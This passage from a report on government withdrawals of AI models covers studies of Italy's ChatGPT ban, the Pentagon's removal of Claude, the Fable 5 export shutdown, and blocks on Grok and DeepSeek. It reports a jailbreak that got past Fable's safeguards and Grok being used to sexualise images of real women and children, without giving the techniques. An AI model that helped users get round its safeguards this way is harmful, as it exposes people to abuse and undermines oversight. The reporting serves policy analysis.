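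The gain was largest two days into the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that they measured only very short-run effects. GitHub Copilot remained available in Italy, so the study doesn't show what would happen if programmers lost every AI tool.

### Sixteen weeks of open-source work

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks: the eight before the ban, the four during it and the four after ChatGPT returned. They matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries and measured three kinds of activity.

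| Activity | During the ban | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (new projects, commits and pull requests) | down 6.4% | no significant change |
| Knowledge sharing (code reviews, issue reports and discussions) | no significant change | up 9.6% |
| Skill acquisition (use of a programming language new to the developer) | down 8.4% | no significant change |

All changes are relative to the period before the ban. The productivity result is the most convincing because output fell when ChatGPT was blocked and recovered when it came back. The confidence interval for the fall is about 2% to 10%. The result for skill acquisition is only weakly significant.

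It is doubtful that access to ChatGPT caused the 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, which the paper presents as a benefit of that access. Italians also had access before the ban, so if ChatGPT encouraged knowledge sharing, the activity should have dropped during the ban and then returned to its old level. Instead, it held steady during the ban and rose above that level afterward. Developers may have been catching up on postponed reviews, or the rise may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

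Productivity fell most among the newest quarter of GitHub users, by 15.2% during the ban, and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced groups showed no significant loss. This seems to contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that less experienced developers gained.

Bonabi and colleagues also tried to rule out that developers had switched tools or evaded the ban. They point out that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were not yet available in the EU. To check for a switch to Copilot, they compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. They regard these results as similar, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude some switching.

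The researchers' check for VPN use is weaker. They repeated the analysis for only the first week, assuming few people were using VPNs yet, and got similar results. But Italians searched for and installed VPNs most in the first few days. If many developers evaded the ban, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

### Share prices and financial analysts

To study what investors thought, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). They classed firms in the information sector and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed because ChatGPT could do or speed up many tasks in those industries.

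During the ban, the shares of exposed Italian firms returned 8.7% less than those of comparable European firms, after allowing for how less exposed firms performed. Smaller and newer Italian firms also lagged, by about 7%. The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly.

The 8.7% gap is too large to reflect only four weeks without ChatGPT. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. The share prices of exposed firms also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation in Italy.

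Much of the gap came from outside Italy. Over the same weeks, exposed firms outperformed other firms by 4.7% in the rest of Europe, while exposed Italian firms trailed other Italian firms by about 4%. The study measured exposure by what AI could do in each industry, not by whether a firm used ChatGPT, so it can't show how much any firm depended on ChatGPT.

The same team found better evidence of lost work among financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firms, so that news about a firm affected both groups. Analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month.

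In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software that detects AI-written text to check which analysts had been using AI. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were greater among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, which makes it more likely that the loss of ChatGPT was responsible rather than something else happening in Italy that April.

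Bertomeu told WashU, his university's news service, that the results show what can go wrong when regulators act without weighing costs and benefits. But the studies measured only costs, and none put a value on the privacy rights that OpenAI granted to return to Italy.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Developers in Austria and France | 2 working days before and after | Releases down about 50% in one group |
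| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Developers in Austria, France and Spain | 4 working days before and after | No overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Developers in France and Portugal | 16 weeks | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | Similar European firms | 4 weeks | Exposed firms' shares down 8.7% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2025 | Foreign analysts of the same firms | Before and during the ban | Fewer forecasts |

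Some of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A developer can delay a release without writing less code, and a share price reflects what investors expect for years ahead.

Bonabi and colleagues say that Kreitmeir and Raschky missed the drop in productivity because they looked at only a few days. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest weekly fall in *Beyond Code*, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Part of the disagreement probably arises because the two teams chose different comparison countries and only Bonabi and colleagues matched individual users.

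The two studies also defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group was about half of all users and included people with six years on GitHub, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' novices were the newest quarter. Perhaps complete beginners needed ChatGPT while people with a few years' experience lost time on its mistakes, but neither study tested this.

All the studies of developers average over people who used ChatGPT and people who didn't, because GitHub doesn't record who had a ChatGPT account. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so many developers probably weren't using it. An average fall of 6.4% across all developers would mean an average fall of 32% among users if a fifth of developers used ChatGPT, or about 13% if half did.

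### What the ban can say about one today

Bonabi and colleagues' estimate gives a rough value for W, the cost of withdrawal. The ban covered 18 Italian working days, so a 6.4% loss adds up to a little over one day's output per developer. M, the cost of migration, was close to zero because the same product came back. K, the cost of rebuilding lost skills, was presumably also close to zero, since few people could have lost a skill in four months of using ChatGPT.

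A similar ban now would affect far more people and more of their work, including work they have handed to coding agents. But office workers today could switch to Gemini or Claude within minutes, while Italians in 2023 had few other chatbots to turn to. Switching that quickly would keep d, the number of days without a fallback, close to zero.

Companies would find a ban harder to evade than individuals did. A person can quickly install a VPN to hide their location, but a company that pays for API access has a contract and a billing address, so the provider knows where it is. If the company had tuned its product to the banned model, it would also have to pay to switch to another one, a cost that the Italian studies could not measure.

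The ban shows that a government could get a popular chatbot switched off within a day and keep it off for four weeks, despite a complaint from the deputy prime minister. But OpenAI cooperated, and most people expected ChatGPT to return, so users had reason to wait. The studies therefore can't show how users or politicians would respond to a permanent withdrawal.

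## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The US Department of Defense began removing Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and intended the removal to last, whereas Italy's users could expect ChatGPT to return. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months, but the department apparently needed between six and a half and seven and a half. This is the best-documented removal of a leading model from working systems, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous staff or from officials and companies with something to gain from their version of events.

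### How Claude became embedded

In late 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, according to contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

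Although the Pentagon had four suppliers under contract, Claude was still the only frontier model on its classified networks in February 2026. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, a defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest model to run on AWS, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. The military's dependence on one model therefore came partly from an earlier choice of cloud supplier.

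Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that the military uses to analyse intelligence and target weapons. Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, according to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. The military used Claude to support its operations in the conflict with Iran, and kept using it after blacklisting Anthropic.

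Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons. It also sat on top of existing software, which made it easier to remove than a model that ran the software underneath.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person with AI four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells such software, and Sankar's figures don't isolate Claude's contribution. But if they are even roughly right, commanders had a strong reason to keep Claude running until another model could take over.

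### The dispute and the order

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated basic rights, or fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon denied wanting to do either, but said a supplier should not restrict lawful military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, said he could not risk a model that might stop working in the middle of a mission.

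The talks failed. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that on 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider. The following week, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

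On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo ordering commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the memo's statement that the products were an "unacceptable supply chain risk" on all the department's systems. But the military kept using them in a war for months. A customer that believed a model was about to fail or do harm could hardly have waited that long.

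The memo also allowed exemptions for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). To get one, a unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. As with the waivers for civilian agencies, the units that depended most on Claude had the best case for keeping it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had such an exemption in June.

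Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) also obtained a second, nearly identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The second memo omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

### The work of removal

The Pentagon first had to find out where it was using Claude. In February it was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. It later ordered contractors to report their reliance on the company and set up a website for reporting compliance. Chat apps are easy to find, but a contractor may have built a model into a product whose military users never see the model's name.

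A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, including workflows its developers had made with Claude Code. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. A company faces the same migration problems when its provider retires a model version, but here fewer people were cleared to do the work.

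People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would need to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements worked as the military expected. Operators would also have to reconsider how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. A military unit with a working replacement could therefore still have trouble exchanging information with a partner that used a different model.

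Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Approval can be slow even when nobody objects to the supplier, as it was for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work. When the Pentagon unveiled the platform with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait for ChatGPT to months of security testing.

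Finally, people had to learn the new model's faults. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss those of its replacement. She thought the risk of relying too much on the AI would be slightly higher at first. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, since they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

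### Staff who delayed

A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others prepared to return to Claude if that happened. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a competitor or remove Claude in a way they could easily reverse.

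Staff had little faith in the order. One IT contractor said career IT people at the Pentagon hated it because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Staff might have moved faster if they had believed Claude was dangerous, so the delays may overstate how much they would resist withdrawing a product with a real safety fault.

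Some staff who did stop using Claude had no good substitute at first. The same official told Reuters that staff were doing some tasks by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel, including searching large datasets, which Claude had done before. This is one person's account and gives no figure for the hours lost, but it shows that staff could still do such work without AI about 15 months after Claude arrived on classified networks. K, the cost of rebuilding lost skills, was therefore probably low for those tasks.

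### Predictions and results

| Prediction | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least three months before the military again had so powerful a tool on classified networks, and perhaps a year or more to replace Claude | People familiar with the dispute, February | Other models had taken over about 90% of classified AI work after six and a half months |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one | Joe Saunders, head of a security contractor, March | Full replacement within seven and a half months, by Palantir's account |
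| More than a month to start the changeover in Iran operations | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, March | The Pentagon was still testing replacements on classified systems in June |
| More frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer | A Pentagon official, February | ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August |

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's forecast, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported the June tests.

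The longest forecasts were too pessimistic. Saunders was describing what happens when a whole system is replaced, but much of the work probably involved changing the model inside a system that the Pentagon had already approved. Senior officials also wanted Claude removed, which may have sped up some approvals. ChatGPT and Grok were slow to arrive on GenAI.mil, which suggests that officials were too optimistic about work without such a deadline.

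On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain how he measured the share, and the last tenth may have been the hardest to move. On 11 October, Sankar said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude.

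If both men were right, the removal ended two to six and a half weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. It may have met the April memo's deadline, and if not, it missed it by at most 12 days. Any unit with an exemption could have kept Claude longer.

Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which is hard to check. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that the Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. But the Pentagon was still testing replacements across its classified systems in early June. If Maven was among those systems, its move took at least three months. The services may also have switched at different times, so an official could truthfully call the main work finished while some users still had Claude.

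### Whether operations suffered

Sankar said the replacement had no operational impact. He has a commercial reason to say so, since he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to choose and switch models. Michael said the transition had "been great". He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the failed negotiations and was defending their result.

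The people who complained had interests of their own, since developers stood to lose tools they had spent months building and contractors faced extra work. One contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. He said this in March, and Michael was talking about newer models six months later, so both may have been right at the time. If so, the daily loss, g, fell partly because competitors' models improved while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude.

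"No operational impact" could mean only that no mission failed or stopped, even if analysts lost hours in Excel and developers rebuilt software they already had. Neither Sankar nor Michael gave figures for speed, errors or staff time before and after the change, so an outsider can't tell whether the quality of intelligence work dipped during the spring and summer.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. The Pentagon had never put Claude on that platform, so the time difference is a poor measure of the harm caused by removing Claude.

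Many defence contractors apparently switched with less trouble. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single model supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor as saying that ten start-ups in his firm's portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it. These companies wanted to keep their military contracts, which gave them an incentive to comply quickly and play down any difficulty.

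### Two court rulings that did not stop the removal

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, the day his original six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

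The Pentagon continued the removal. According to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026), a senior official reaffirmed the blacklisting a week later. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael argued the other designation still applied because the appeals court in Washington had not suspended it.

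On 25 September, that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 20 October, seventeen former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. By then, the Pentagon had moved to other models. Even if Anthropic won a rehearing, the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude. If it did bring Claude back, it would face many of the same costs again.

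### What made the removal possible

The Pentagon had advantages in removing Claude that another customer might lack. Three competing companies already had contracts for similar work, and within hours of Hegseth's February order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Hegseth could also give one order to the whole organisation and require suppliers to comply as a condition of their contracts. A provider that withdraws a public model has no such power over its customers.

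The Pentagon also had time, because Claude kept working while staff built and tested replacements. Any team that waited to switch could keep d, the number of days without a fallback, close to zero. Anthropic didn't cut off access, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during combat and had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon. If a dangerous fault had forced an immediate shutdown in March, the military would have had no other frontier model approved for its classified networks.

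Most of the cost therefore fell under migration (M), which meant rebuilding workflows, reconnecting data, getting approvals and retraining people. Nobody has published a total. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and also expected lost productivity. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but W excludes losses to the provider, and much of that loss may come from customers outside the military.

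### Proposals for replaceable military models

Michael came to see the reliance on Claude as a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said the Pentagon should have several models because any one of them could fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as models with public weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar says users who build applications choose among them. A customer can keep using a model with public weights whatever its supplier decides, but would still need an alternative if the model had a fault.

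*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a more complete design. Commercial models would analyse data and return their answers in one standard format. State-owned software would assign each task to a model, apply the military's rules and keep a record. A person would have to approve any action with serious consequences. The state would also control when a model version changes and could return to an earlier one.

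If a supplier withdrew its model, the software would send the work to another model or fall back on a reduced service that the military had planned in advance. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In early 2026, Claude's users on classified networks would probably have failed that test for some tasks, though those who could do the work in Excel would have been able to continue more slowly.

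The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it. It outlines their own proprietary design, whose inner workings they don't disclose. A standard format, like a gateway, makes it easier to connect a new model but doesn't ensure good answers, so the military would still have to test every standby model and get it approved.

Such a design also weakens a supplier's ability to limit what the military does with its model. Wei and Shu consider this an advantage, but it would be a drawback to someone who wants AI companies to be able to refuse dangerous uses, even though the design would also help the military drop a faulty model quickly.

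The software that connects users to models can also become hard to replace. An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the department would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". In Maven, however, Palantir owns much of that software, and its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven more easily than in February, but removing Palantir would mean replacing the software that connects the models to the military's data and users.

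## Models and chatbots blocked by governments, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon gave its staff six months to stop using Claude. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce got Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide within hours. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days and returned about 19 days later. In 2025 and 2026, governments in Europe and Asia also restricted the chatbots DeepSeek and Grok, and the effects on existing users differed greatly.

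### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was open to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost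 access to Fable.

### How an order about nationality reached everyone

The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A provider can usually tell which country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

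Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules cover a chatbot. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. The department has also traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the essay finds little support for this in how the rules treat ordinary software.

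The decision involved few people. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the fault

The government objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Semafor's *White House’s export limits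 on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, a fear that China had obtained Mythos.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to other models would stop nearly every new release.

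The two sides disagreed about how much Fable could help an attacker who got past its safeguards. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

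If those tests are right, the shutdown prevented little harm, because an attacker could do the same with a model still on sale. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government never published its own. The benefit of withdrawing a dangerous model depends on the best alternative left to attackers, just as the daily loss g depends on the best alternative left to ordinary users.

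Anthropic has since proposed that companies and governments score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find it

With such a scale, the two sides could have argued about the same facts before the shutdown, though it would not settle every case.

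### How access returned

The first users got access back after two weeks. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could enforce this condition because checking customers against a list is much easier than checking every user's nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

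Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to stop the technique Amazon had reported. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended.

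The fix, a new classifier, also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos users outside the approved list still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

### What customers lost

The best evidence comes from programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Claude's coding tool can record the model's name in a pull request's description, so Hua could see who switched and to which model.

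| Period | Pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| First two weeks after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, three quarters of the pull requests named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers opened about five pull requests a day during the suspension, slightly more than before Fable's launch.

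When Hua included pull requests that named no model, the difference shrank to 0.5 points, with an upper limit of 3.3. A developer who opened five pull requests a day would open 95 in 19 days. If losing Fable did not change that number, it would have reduced each developer's merged pull requests by about half a pull request, and by at most about three.

The main weakness is that merging is a crude measure of lost work. Even before Fable came out, more than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged within a week, and in a sample Hua checked, the developer who wrote the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases. The measure would miss a developer who needed an extra hour to finish the same change. One alternative calculation that gave every developer equal weight did find a barely significant difference of 3.6 points. Hua also left out the first weekend, when any confusion was probably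 greatest.

Companies that had built Fable into their products reported little trouble. Notion, which makes note and document software, switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8 and rated the incident "minor" (Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026)). Cosmic, a content management company, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it did the same automatically, with no downtime. Both companies have a reason to sound reliable, but changing the model name could plausibly fix a product that had used Fable for only three days.

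One American customer, Legion LegalTech, alleged much worse damage. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In its complaint, Legion called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Fable's three days of public use, and a company seeking an injunction has to show that it can't wait.

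Security teams may have lost more than programmers did, because Anthropic describes Mythos as better than any other model at finding flaws. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), a former White House official said the halt left defenders less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. More than a hundred technology executives made a similar argument to the government. These predictions come from people who wanted the models back and who gave no count of flaws that went unrepaired.

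Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mainly because of the restrictions, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that governments could take similar action in the future (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

### The cost of withdrawal after three days

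For most Fable users, every term in the withdrawal formula was close to zero. Opus 4.8 did nearly the same work, which kept g small, and it was available immediately, so d was a few hours at most. Migrating often meant only changing a setting, which kept M small. Nobody had lost a skill in three days, so K was zero.

Three days is also too short to build much around a model. At six hours per prompt, as in the earlier migration example, three people working full time from the launch could have adapted 12 of that company's 40 prompts by Friday evening, and the company's old prompts for Opus 4.8 would still have worked.

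After a year, the same company would probably have adapted everything to Fable and stopped maintaining its older prompts. The older model it would fall back on might also be close to retirement, since Anthropic has typically retired versions about 14 months after release. Both changes would make a withdrawal more disruptive, but the Fable case can't show how much each contributes, because the model was new and its predecessor was still running.

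Developers' slow return to Fable also suggests weak dependence, although price may be part of the reason. From 8 July, subscription plans no longer included Fable, and subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later. They acted because users of the social network X were using Grok in early January to undress or sexualise real women and children in photographs.

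Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked Grok under rules about online content. Indonesia requires online services to keep prohibited material off their systems. Malaysia's regulator had sent X and xAI formal notices under the country's communications law on 3 and 8 January, and said the measures described in their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. A national regulator can block a website but can't remove one feature from it, so people who used Grok only for text lost it too.

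The blocks were easy to evade. Malaysia's interfered with the system that translates web addresses, and Grok's account posted on X that a VPN would get around it. Neither country appears to have published figures on evasion or lost work. Other chatbots remained available, so anyone who wanted help with an essay could switch to one immediately.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after its regulator said the required safeguards were in place. After X described its measures in a letter, Indonesia restored access on 1 February and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations returned. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January could still get it to produce sexualised images of people, so the fix was incomplete when the two countries restored access.

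### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

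The Garante had issued the same kind of order against ChatGPT in 2023, but OpenAI had cooperated by blocking Italian users. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, though people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it. The order set no end date, and DeepSeek's refusal to accept European law left no obvious way to negotiate a return.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February 2025 by agreement with the country's privacy regulator, which had advised it to do so. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

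Korea's measure resembled what the AI Act calls a withdrawal, and the Fable shutdown resembled a recall. Korea kept new users from becoming dependent on the app without taking it away from existing ones, so W was close to zero. But the measure did not stop DeepSeek from collecting existing users' data during the inquiry.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies could offer the same models from their own computers, which neither order would cover. This suits a privacy regulator that objects to where the data go, but it would be a serious problem for a government worried about what the model can do.

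### Whether the fault or the pressure ended the blocks

The American government faced growing pressure to restore Fable. The executives wrote on 14 June, and four members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Legion sued five days later. But Sacks had already said on the first weekend that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem, and the controls ended after it did. The pressure may have made officials more willing to accept the fix quickly.

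The new classifier was for Fable, so it doesn't explain why Mythos began to return first. Commerce made Mythos acceptable by choosing who could use it. If Anthropic was right that the reported fault was minor, the classifier also let both sides end the dispute without either admitting a mistake.

In Indonesia and Malaysia, most of the pressure fell on X, which also faced investigations elsewhere over the images. Both governments accepted safeguards that later tests showed were unreliable. The clearest case of a company correcting the specific practices a regulator had identified was in South Korea. The corrections took ten weeks, and existing users lost nothing during that time.

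| Order | Users affected | Notice to users | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | New users, and existing ones only in part | None | No end date set | DeepSeek rejected European jurisdiction |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, February 2025 | New app users only | None | 72 days | Downloads resumed after privacy changes |
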